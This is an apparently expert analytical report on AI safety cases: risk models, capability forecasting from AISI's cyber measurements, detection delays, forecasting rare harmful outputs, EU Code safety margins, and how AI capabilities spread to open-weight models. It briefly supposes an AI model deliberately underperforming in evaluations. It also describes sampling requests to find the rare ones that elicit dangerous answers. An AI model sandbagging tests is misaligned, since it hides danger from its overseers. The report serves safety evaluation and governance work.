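A causal risk model covers only the routes that someone has listed. Where an attacker can choose between several independent routes, and can try them all, the chance that at least one works is

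1 − (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × … × (1 − Pₖ),

where each P is the chance of success by one route. If analysts list a route with a 3.1% chance and overlook another with a 10% chance, the true figure is about 12.8%, four times their estimate.

Engineers sometimes add a "leak" term to a risk model to allow for causes that nobody has listed. Murray and colleagues recognise its importance but set it to zero for simplicity, which assumes that the listed routes are the only ones. That assumption is acceptable for comparing defences, because the missing routes may affect each option about equally, but not for excluding a hazard, because they may account for most of the danger. A developer who wants to exclude a hazard should choose a value for the leak and state it, even though the value will be a guess. The hazard can't be excluded if the conclusion depends on the leak being zero.

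Goemans and colleagues also leave open how a developer could know that it has found all the relevant risk models. They say this kind of uncertainty may be the core challenge for AI safety cases.

A developer can also estimate every step correctly for its own AI model and still misjudge the danger, because attackers can use several models. Suppose an attack has two necessary steps and an unaided attacker has a 1% chance of succeeding at each. Alder raises the chance at the first step to 90% but doesn't help with the second. Another company's AI model, Cedar, does the reverse. An attacker using either model alone succeeds 0.9% of the time, so each company can make a sound bottleneck argument about its own product, but an attacker using both succeeds 81% of the time.

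A bottleneck argument should therefore assume that the attacker has the best other tools available, including open-weight models with their safeguards removed and specialised tools for the field. Alder's makers would give the attacker Cedar in both arms of the test and measure what Alder adds. This deliberately makes the test harder to pass, but it also makes responsibility harder to assign. If Cedar is already public, releasing Alder raises the attacker's chance of success from 0.9% to 81%. The same jump occurs if the order is reversed, so whichever company releases second appears to cause nearly all of the harm, although the two models contribute equally.

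### A laboratory check in biology

Without a detailed risk model, test scores may not be enough to exclude a biological hazard. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which assessed recent AI models from several companies and sorted them into green, yellow and red zones. Yellow called for stronger safeguards and a controlled release. For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory could not rule out that most of the AI models belonged in the yellow zone. It said any further claim would require detailed threat modelling and a more thorough assessment. The AI models did well on questions about relevant knowledge, but without an account of the remaining steps to harm, nobody could say how much that knowledge would help an attacker.

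In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published the laboratory trial of 153 novices mentioned at the start, which directly tested some of those steps. Of those with access to AI models, 5.2% (about four people) completed the whole sequence of harmless stand-in tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five people) of those who had only the internet.

By pooling the results of the individual tasks, the researchers also estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The middle figure happens to equal the increase in the five-step example, where going from 50% to 70% at each step raised the total more than fivefold. If a developer applied the whole interval to five independent steps, the result could be anything from a fall of nearly 80% to an increase of more than a hundredfold. (The top of that range is possible only if the chances start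 low, since none can exceed 100%.)

The number of people who finished, with four successes against five, gives a much narrower range for the effect on the whole sequence: a rough 95% interval of about 0.2 to 2.8 times. A fivefold increase is therefore unlikely for these tasks and AI models. The researchers measured the whole sequence, so the result includes any correlation between the steps and they did not have to estimate it.

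The trial did not confirm a large uplift, but it was too small to exclude one. If AI had truly doubled the completion rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have found a statistically significant difference only about one time in four. To have an 80% chance of finding one, the researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group, four times as many as they had.

A developer could still use the result in a risk model by taking 2.8 as the highest plausible uplift for the laboratory stage. Multiplying separate estimates for each task would give a much higher figure. The developer would also have to estimate how many people would attempt such an attack, whether they could obtain what the trial's organisers provided, and how much harm a successful attack would do. The 2.8 figure applies only to novices using AI models from mid-2025.

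## Forecasting capability, and how long an exclusion lasts

The results of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial apply only to AI models from mid-2025, and every exclusion has a similar limit. A developer measures ability on one date and relies on the result until the next assessment, so it is forecasting that ability will stay below the capability threshold until then. Developers often leave this forecast unstated, but it can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

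### The time left before ability reaches a threshold

If ability grows at a steady exponential rate,

time left = doublings to the threshold × doubling time.

A threshold eight times above present ability is three doublings away, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

| Doubling time | Time until ability grows eightfold | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 24 months | 1.7 times |
| 4.7 months | 14 months | 2.4 times |
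| 4 months | 12 months | 2.8 times |
| 2 months | 6 months | 8 times |

The last column gives the smallest gap for which checks every six months are frequent enough. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, a developer who checks twice a year can exclude a hazard only if the threshold is more than 2.4 times present ability.

The formula describes improvement across successive AI models. A released AI model does not improve at this rate, although users may still learn to get more out of it. An exclusion for a single released AI model can therefore last longer than a company's general claim that its AI models are not yet dangerous in some category.

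A developer that underestimates a model's present ability will also overestimate how long an exclusion lasts. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, measured the longest hacking tasks that AI models could complete half the time, with length defined as the hours a human expert would need. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex could complete tasks of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. That difference is about 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at the rate Lyptus found. A developer that tested with the smaller budget would therefore expect an exclusion to last ten months longer than it should if an attacker could pay for the larger one.

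### The British estimates for cyber-attacks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) sharply revised its estimate of the doubling time within a few months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) describes a set of tasks in which AI models find and exploit weaknesses in isolated computer systems. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It uses an AI model's results to calculate a time horizon, the length of task at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes.

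In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best AI models was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it put the figure at 4.7 months. A developer that had excluded the cyber hazard in November because the threshold was eight times its models' time horizon would have expected the exclusion to last until November 2027. The February estimate would have brought that date forward to January 2027. Two models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend implied. AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

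The jump was large. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was completing all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Going from 16 minutes to 8 hours takes almost five doublings, which would have taken 39 months at the November rate and 23 months at the February rate, but it took about eight. (Six tasks are a small sample, and Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best AI model of its time at this work, so the true pace was probably somewhat slower.)

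AISI had checked how much its February estimate depended on any one AI model by leaving the models out one at a time. This gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so an eightfold rise would take 12 to 15 months. This narrow range reflects only which past models were in the sample, so it could not show whether the next ones would follow the same trend. AISI cautions that its curve is not a prediction.

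AISI also ran out of sufficiently hard tasks. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so an AI model that completes nearly every task could have a time horizon anywhere above that. Partly for this reason, AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, success rates are so high that it cannot calculate a time horizon. A developer in this position knows the model's minimum ability but cannot work out how much longer an exclusion will last.

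Other estimates differ, partly because they start in different years. Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. At those rates, an eightfold rise would take 29 or 17 months. A longer record depends less on any one AI model, but it includes years of slower progress. AISI used METR's results on general software tasks to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024.

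The number of doublings left before a threshold is harder to estimate than the doubling time. AISI measures ability in hours of expert work, while companies define their thresholds with phrases like "material uplift", and nobody has established how many hours correspond to that. If a developer places the threshold four times too high, it overestimates the time left by two doublings, or about nine months at the February rate. AISI says its results do not show when AI will reach a given threshold, or how well the measured skills would work against defended systems.

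### A test that was supposed to last the year

AISI later spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences than its earlier ones and no planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no AI model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reported that two already had. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”, cel mai dificil test*, a Romanian news article, reports that AISI had been raising its forecasts throughout the year and progress was still faster than it expected.

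Steady growth in capability can produce an abrupt change from no successes to nothing but successes. If an attack has 20 independent steps and an AI model has an 80% chance of completing each one, it completes the whole attack about 1% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the attack 82% of the time. A developer who tracked only whole attacks would see almost no progress until shortly before the AI model became dangerous. Partial results, such as the average number of steps completed, would give earlier warning.

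The forecast may have been wrong partly because the network was easier than AISI intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range, NCSC urges orgs to revisit* (2026) reports that a router fault let the AI models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had also switched off some Windows protections for technical reasons, and no human defenders were watching. These flaws limit what the result shows about real networks. They probably don't fully explain the forecast's error, since GPT-5.6 Sol still failed.

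Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises the country's organisations on computer security, responded by telling them to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. In June, the heads of the cyber agencies of the UK, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had warned that assumptions about cyber risk could become outdated "in months, not years", as Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) reports. This advice is for organisations defending their networks, but a developer who excludes cyber hazards from direct testing relies on the same assumptions about what AI can do.

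AISI's two trend estimates and its prediction for Zero Energy were all too low. That does not prove that forecasters usually underestimate progress, because the news reports when AI models pass a test early but not when they keep failing one. But underestimating progress is a more serious error than overestimating it, because it can lead a developer to release a dangerous AI model untested.

### How long a crossing can go unnoticed

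A developer that tests regularly can still be late in noticing that its AI models have crossed a threshold. Bova, Di Stefano and Han developed a theory of this delay in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024). They put danger on a single scale, here from 0 to 10, and assume that evaluators have tests for different levels of it and that no test indicates more danger than the AI model poses. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level that any test detects, so it can be too low but never too high.

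Each level has a detection rate, r, which is higher where evaluators have invested in better tests. If the rate is constant, the chance that evaluators have still not noticed the crossing of a threshold T when the true level of danger has reached y is

e^(−r × (y − T)).

If the rate varies, r × (y − T) becomes the sum of the rates over the levels between T and y (formally, an integral).

Bova and colleagues set the threshold at 5, let danger rise by 1 each period, and compare strong tests with weak ones that have a quarter of the detection rate. Detection rates of 2 and 0.5 reproduce their results. On average, the strong tests detect that danger has crossed the threshold after 0.5 periods, and the weak ones after 1.5. Bova and colleagues then assume that evaluators have few tests for severe dangers, so the detection rate drops to 0.1 above level 6 for both kinds of test.

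| Where the tests work | Chance that strong tests miss the crossing | Chance that weak tests miss it |
|---|---|---|
| At every level | Below 0.01% | 8% |
| Mostly below level 6, threshold at 5 | 9% | 41% |
| Mostly below level 6, threshold well above 6 | Over 80% | Over 80% |

In the bottom row, the strong tests are no better than the weak ones because the result depends on the quality of testing above the threshold. AISI's time-horizon tasks have a similar gap, as only six are eight hours or longer and none is longer than twelve.

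The average delay can hide this problem. When the weak tests lose most of their power above level 6, their average delay falls from 1.5 periods to 1.27, even though they miss the crossing 41% of the time. The average falls because it counts only the crossings that evaluators notice, and many of those they would have noticed late are now missed.

Investment determines how the detection rates change over time. In one simulation, competition leads developers to spend less and less on new tests. Early spending keeps the estimates accurate until the AI models advance beyond what the well-funded tests cover, and then the estimates suddenly fall far behind. A developer's record of accurate estimates is therefore weak evidence that the next one will be accurate. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the current level of ability and tests for more severe dangers.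 Evaluators who test only near the current level underestimate danger by more each year, while those who test only around the danger threshold cannot see AI models approaching it.

The theory relates these quantities but doesn't establish how long the delay is in practice. Bova and colleagues used illustrative numbers and left a real case study to later work, because detection rates are difficult to infer from published evaluations. They also assume that each rise in danger gives testers an independent chance to detect it. That assumption would fail if an AI model deliberately underperformed, or if testers used the same poor prompts each time, because the error that hid the danger in one test would hide it in the next. Real delays could then be much longer than the formula implies.

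### Behaviour too rare to appear in a test

Some hazards depend more on how many people use an AI model than on new abilities. A model may refuse dangerous requests in every test and still answer one in a million of them after release. If 1,000 test requests produce no failures, the rule of three excludes only failure rates above 0.3%. At a rate of 0.3%, a million similar requests would produce 3,000 failures.

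In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from the same number of requests by estimating each request's chance of producing the dangerous behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. An AI model's answers vary between attempts, so a request has some chance of producing the behaviour even if it did not do so in the test. For some behaviours, they calculate this directly from the probabilities that the model assigns to each next word. For others, they ask the same question many times and count how often the behaviour appears.

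The requests with the highest elicitation probabilities account for most of the risk. Jones and colleagues take the ten highest in the test set, fit a line relating a request's rarity to its elicitation probability, and extend the line to requests rarer than any in the test. They look for a pattern in which the logarithm of the elicitation probability shrinks by a constant factor each time requests become ten times rarer. The table shows an invented case in which it halves.

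| How rare the request is | Chance that it produces the behaviour | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

In a test of 1,000 requests, even the most dangerous request would almost certainly get a harmless answer. Over 100,000 requests, the developer should expect at least one that gets a harmful answer about one time in ten. An attacker who found that request would only have to repeat it to get a harmful answer.

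The researchers tested the method by generating 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then comparing forecasts from small samples with what happened in larger ones. When they used 900 requests to forecast the most dangerous of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a standard bell-shaped distribution.

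Some forecasts missed by far more than a factor of ten, which is already a wide margin. The average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50. In a more realistic but smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of dangerous information. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst request would work more than half the time. Such forecasts are useful for deciding where to test further, but a developer who used one to exclude a hazard would need to leave a large margin.

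The experiments also forecast over a much smaller range than a real release would require. Their longest forecasts went from 100 test requests to 500,000 later ones, a factor of 5,000, whereas going from 1,000 test requests to a billion real ones is a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues believe the method would extend that far but could not check. They also drew the test requests and the later ones from the same source. Real attackers change their approach when a request fails, so the requests after release may be more dangerous than any the developer sampled.

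An exclusion based on this method holds for a certain number of requests, so how long it lasts depends on usage. If the forecast puts the first reliable attack at about 10 million requests and users send a million a day, the exclusion lasts about ten days. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release and updating the forecast as usage grows. This would also reduce the problem of unrepresentative test requests, because the developer would be measuring the requests users send.

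### Trigger points, margins and dates in the European Code

The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories whose AI models fall under its Safety and Security chapter to plan for changes in capability and to define risk tiers for those models in advance. CSET explains that the tiers must be measurable and based on capability, and that setting them early prevents a company from changing how much risk it accepts just before a release.

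Between full assessments, a company has to run lighter checks at trigger points it chooses. These can be dates, amounts of training compute, stages of development, or changes in who can use the AI model and with what tools. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin places these checks early in the process and the full assessment before the model goes on the market. Using several kinds of trigger is sensible, because dates alone would miss a sudden jump in capability and a compute limit would miss gains from better tools. But the lighter checks do not have to meet the Code's standards for full evaluations, including its standard for elicitation. In the terms used by Bova and colleagues, they may have a low detection rate and reveal only late that a model has crossed a threshold.

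The Code also requires a safety margin when a company decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for improvements in ability after the assessment, for tests that failed to bring out an AI model's full ability, and for safeguards that attackers might get around. The company may also have to widen it if similar assessments have proved inaccurate in the past, as AISI's cyber forecasts did. The Code does not set a figure, but the expiry formula gives a minimum:

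margin in doublings = (time between checks + time to finish the assessment + time to put safeguards in place) ÷ doubling time.

Suppose a company checks every six months, takes two months to finish an assessment and needs another three to prepare its safeguards. It has to act 11 months before its AI models reach the threshold. If ability doubles every 8 months, the company should stop excluding the hazard once its AI models are within a factor of 2.6 of the threshold. If ability doubles every 4.7 months, the factor is about 5, and at 4 months it is nearly 7. Errors in measuring ability or placing the threshold would require an even wider margin.

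Finally, the company has to estimate when one of its AI models will exceed the highest risk tier that any of them has reached so far. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must explain its assumptions. This makes the forecast behind an exclusion explicit, so regulators can later compare it with what happened. A range is much more useful than a single date, since AISI's doubling time estimates from November 2025 and February 2026 give dates ten months apart for an eightfold rise.

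The estimate covers only the company's own AI models. If an exclusion depends on attackers not having some ability at all, the company also has to estimate the diffusion lag, the time a capability takes to spread from the leading developer to everyone else.

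## Models of how capabilities spread

How long an AI capability takes to spread beyond its first developer depends on how others obtain it. Training an equivalent model may take them years, but if someone publishes one, they only have to download it. Estimating this diffusion lag therefore also requires guessing which route the capability will take.

### Four routes out of the leading developer

Training a model to a given level of performance gets cheaper every year, because researchers find better algorithms and manufacturers sell faster processors for the same money. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) gives the example of an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train to a certain accuracy in 2017 and $5 in 2021, which is a fall by a factor of nearly four a year. In 2022 the company Mosaic claimed to match OpenAI's GPT-3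 for a tenth of its 2020 price, a fall by a factor of just over three a year. Leading developers can slow the spread of capabilities through cheaper training by keeping their algorithms secret, although others may find the same improvements independently.

A developer can also publish an AI model's parameters, or weights, which gives the capability to everyone at once. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can later remove the files. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to casual misuse, although existing copies stay in circulation.

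Distillation, or training on another AI model's outputs, lets a developer acquire some of that model's ability without repeating the research. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (2026) reports that the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of improving its Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable. Semafor's *It’s time to learn to live with open-source AI* reports that some experts doubt the accusation.

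The last route is theft or a leak. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that Meta fought to take down weights that had begun to spread, a few months before it released Llama 2 openly in July 2023. A thief could take an AI model before its developer releases or even announces it, and outsiders might never find out.

Attackers need only one of these routes, so the lag is the shortest of the four. If training an equivalent AI model would take an attacker four years but another company will publish one in six months, the lag is at most six months, and a better estimate of training costs would not change that limit.

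### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues built a diffusion model, a simplified account of who gets a capability and when, that assumes everyone trains their own AI models. An AI model's performance depends on how much its developer spends on computation and how efficiently that money turns into performance. As efficiency improves, a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. The same budget also buys higher performance, which they call the performance effect.

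Models of how capabilities spread follow three kinds of actor. Large compute investors spend heavily to advance the frontier, secondary actors have substantial but smaller budgets, and compute-limited actors include individuals and academic researchers. A capability appears when performance passes a certain level. The large investors reach that level first, then the secondary actors, and finally the compute-limited actors. By then, the large investors have moved on to capabilities that nobody else has.

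This lead matters less if performance has a ceiling. Programs could recognise over 99% of handwritten digits by the early 2000s, so further improvements added little and slower developers caught up. Many attacks may have a similar ceiling, because an attacker only needs an AI model good enough for the attack. The leaders could still use their stronger AI models for defence, but Pilz and colleagues warn that this won't work everywhere. For example, even a very capable protein predictor may not find cures for toxic agents that someone developed with a weaker one.

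The theory assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from efficiency gains, and that nobody uses an AI model they did not train. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that none of these assumptions is realistic. Leading companies have increased their spending faster than others and keep some of their advances to themselves, both of which would lengthen the lag. If a developer released its model's weights, others could use the model without training their own, and the lag would disappear.

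### A formula for the time to catch up

Pilz and colleagues do not calculate how long diffusion takes, and the extended version of their paper (2023) cautions that its curves make no empirical claims. But their assumptions imply a simple formula. Suppose the leader first reaches a capability with a budget L, and the cost of reaching it then falls by a factor of g every year. After t years it costs L/gᵗ. A follower with a budget F can afford it once L/gᵗ = F, which gives

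catch-up time in years = ln(L/F) / ln(g).

| Follower's budget | Efficiency gain of 3 times a year | 6 times a year | 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the leader's | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 0.6 years |
| One hundredth | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.1 years |
| One ten-thousandth | 8.4 years | 5.1 years | 2.2 years |

The first two rates are those used earlier for better algorithms. The last is extreme, but even at that rate a developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget needs more than a year. Because the time needed depends on the logarithm of the budget ratio, a developer with a ten-thousandth of the leader's budget takes only twice as long as one with a hundredth.

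If budgets are counted in dollars rather than operations, g should also account for cheaper hardware. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years, or grows by a factor of 1.4 a year. Combined with a threefold annual gain from algorithms, this shortens the 4.2 years to 3.2.

Followers also increase their budgets. If a follower's compute grows fourfold a year while algorithms improve threefold, the gap closes by a factor of twelve a year, and the delay falls from 4.2 years to 1.9. If the leader spends more after reaching the capability, this delay doesn't change, but the leader's next capability becomes harder for followers to match.

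### How far behind open-weight AI models are

Most measurements compare the best open-weight AI models with the best closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's service or its partners. The research organisation Epoch AI scores both on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The lag averaged four months, compared with three in Epoch AI's earlier analysis, which covered January 2023 to October 2025.

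"Not significantly better" is a generous standard. Epoch AI re-estimated the scores many times from random resamples of the data and counted an open-weight AI model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. If Epoch AI had required a higher score outright, the 2026 lag would have been six months. Epoch AI also warns that its method may understate the gap. Open-weight AI models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them to public ones, and the leading companies do not always release their best AI models.

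The measured lag also depends on the starting date. Suppose a closed AI model reaches some level in January, no better one appears until June, and an open-weight AI model reaches the January level in September. Epoch AI's method would count from June and give a lag of about three months. The relevant figure for an exclusion is the eight months the capability took to spread.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) measures an open-weight AI model's lag from the release of the closed AI model with the most similar results. AISI gave two open-weight AI models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed AI models released four months before it. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed AI model released five months before it.

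AISI also ran a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI summarises these results as a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight AI models released between January and September 2025. But V4-Pro did worse on the simulated attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier for cyber-attacks, so V4-Pro's lag on that test was longer than AISI's range. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. It also made no special effort to bring out the open-weight AI models' full ability, so it probably underestimated that ability slightly.

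Newer figures are no lower. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) uses a cyber version of Epoch AI's index and finds Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 at the level closed AI models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, includes a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (June 2026) gives a shorter, general estimate. It uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combination of benchmarks, and finds that GLM-5.2 matched an AI model 3.4 months older.

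| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, 2023 to 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 by the stricter standard) |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General ability, GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks, two AI models | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
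| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber ability, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

It's hard to tell from these figures whether the lag is shrinking. AISI found that it had narrowed, while Epoch AI's general figure rose slightly, and the choice of method can affect the estimate more than the trend does. For example, *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 report in which Epoch AI put the lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, but Epoch AI's later average of three months covers part of the same period.

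A short lag can also mean a large difference in ability when progress is fast. At the doubling time AISI estimated in February 2026, a lag of 4 to 7 months means that the leading models can complete tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as those the models behind them can complete. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was significantly less capable than the best closed American models.

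### Why the measured lags are shorter than the formula's

The formula predicts a delay of years, but the measured delay is only months. This is partly because the companies behind the best open-weight AI models are not short of money, so assuming a hundredth of the leader's budget is too low for most comparisons. But the formula also fails when it uses estimates of the compute that developers spent.

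Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 5.0 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Its estimate for Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, is 5.8 × 10²⁴, 86 times less. With algorithms improving threefold a year, the formula predicts that a developer with Kimi's compute would need about four years to match Grok 4, but Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher than Grok 4 after less than seven months.

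Grok 4 is a poor guide to what its level of ability required, however. A month after its release, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored higher with an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, less than a seventh as many. The formula treats the leader's spending as the minimum cost of a capability, and xAI seems to have spent far more than the minimum. (Epoch AI labels both of these compute estimates speculative.)

Kimi K2.5 used about one eleventh as much compute as GPT-5, so the formula predicts a lag of 2.2 years at a threefold rate and 1.4 years at a sixfold rate. In under six months, Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5, which is well inside the margin of error. Kimi K2.5 still caught up several times faster than the formula predicts.

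Other routes could account for much of the remaining difference. Developers of open-weight AI models can study one another's weights and published methods, and some may distil closed AI models. A follower also knows that a capability is achievable, so it can skip some of the failed experiments that the leader ran. If developers tune their AI models to public benchmarks, the scores exaggerate how much they have caught up. The leaders' secrecy should make followers slower than the formula predicts, so it does not help to explain the difference.

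The formula also estimates when a particular actor could train an equivalent AI model alone, whereas the measured lags show when some well-funded company first released one with open weights. For an individual with a ten-thousandth of the leader's budget, the formula gives 8.4 years at the threefold rate, but that individual can download an open-weight AI model on the day of its release. A developer who used the formula to argue that small groups will lack a capability for years would be ignoring downloads, which are the most likely way for those groups to get it.

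Measured open-weight lags can overstate how long a government attacker would take to gain a capability. A state might train or steal an AI model stronger than any company has published, and a comparison of public releases would not include it.

### Why a dangerous capability may spread at a different speed

Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks in July 2026, but far less well at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test by the British and American institutes using ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. The institutes measured how far each AI model got towards taking control of the target. The Decoder reports average scores of 32.2% for Kimi K3, 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 76.2% for the leading American models, which were tested without their outer safeguards. The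 American models achieved full control in 20 of the 41 tasks, and the two open-weight models in none.

The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so a rival that trains on Claude's outputs can learn little about hacking from them. If so, a leading developer's safeguards can slow the spread of a dangerous ability even while general ability spreads quickly. But Moonshot may have put little effort into training Kimi K3 on hacking, and the test results fit either explanation.

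The gap narrowed soon afterwards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic in September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 was strong at building complete exploits without human help. Anthropic had announced the first model able to do this, Claude Mythos Preview, about five months earlier. Anthropic has a commercial interest in presenting a rival's product as dangerous, but its researchers also cite CAISI's assessment, which ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for cyber ability. A developer who had assumed in July that attackers could not download such a model would have had to abandon that assumption within about two months.

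Scoring rules can change whether open-weight or closed AI models appear to be ahead. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) re-examines a benchmark of work with cyber threat intelligence. On one part of it, the median open-weight model scored 0.63 and the median closed model 0.43. With a different metric, the open-weight median was still 0.63, but the closed median was 0.70.

There is much less evidence about biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026) reports that SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. But Opus 4.7 refused so many cyber tasks that SaferAI could not finish that benchmark. Such refusals lower a closed model's score, which makes the lag look shorter. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results. A developer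 who needs to estimate the lag for biological weapons therefore has to measure it separately.

### Availability is not the same as use

Once a capability is available, people still need hardware, skill and a reason to use it. The largest open-weight AI models need more memory than a home computer has. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that AI models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year, so people who can use only their own machines wait longer for new capabilities.

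Renting computers removes most of that delay, and for cyber-attacks it is cheap. AISI estimated that a full-length run of its simulated network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the older Claude models. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before the fixes had reached users, at about $1,000 per exploit.

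Skill and access to the target remain obstacles. Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack, which had no active defenders, in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems if someone directed it to and gave it a way into the network. In biology, an attacker would also have to do physical laboratory work, where the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial gained no significant advantage from AI models.

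The date of availability is therefore the earliest date a group could use a capability, and harm may come much later or not at all. A developer should still use that date for a bounding estimate, because nobody has measured how long attackers take to adopt a new AI model.

### What it would take to verify a diffusion model

A diffusion model is unverified until someone has compared its predictions with what happened afterwards. Matching past data is not enough, because anyone can adjust the assumed rate of efficiency gain until the formula fits. A gain of about 170 times a year would make the formula match the dates of GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5, but that does not make the rate believable or the next prediction correct.

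A proper test would need several kinds of data:

- results on fixed tests of dangerous capabilities, which the testers keep private so that developers cannot train on them
- the date on which each capability first appeared at a leading developer, including in unreleased AI models
- the compute that each follower used, and whether it trained on other AI models' outputs
- a record of the capabilities that have not yet spread

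Leaving out the capabilities that have not spread would make diffusion look faster than it is. Suppose ten capabilities appeared at the leading developers a year ago. Five reached open-weight AI models after four months, and the other five still haven't. The average lag among those that spread is four months, but the average for all ten is at least eight.

Developers who rely on a minimum lag need to know how often capabilities spread sooner. To show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of capabilities take longer than six months, a developer would need about 29 independent cases with no exceptions. The cyber results above come from a handful of AI models, several of them from the same company.

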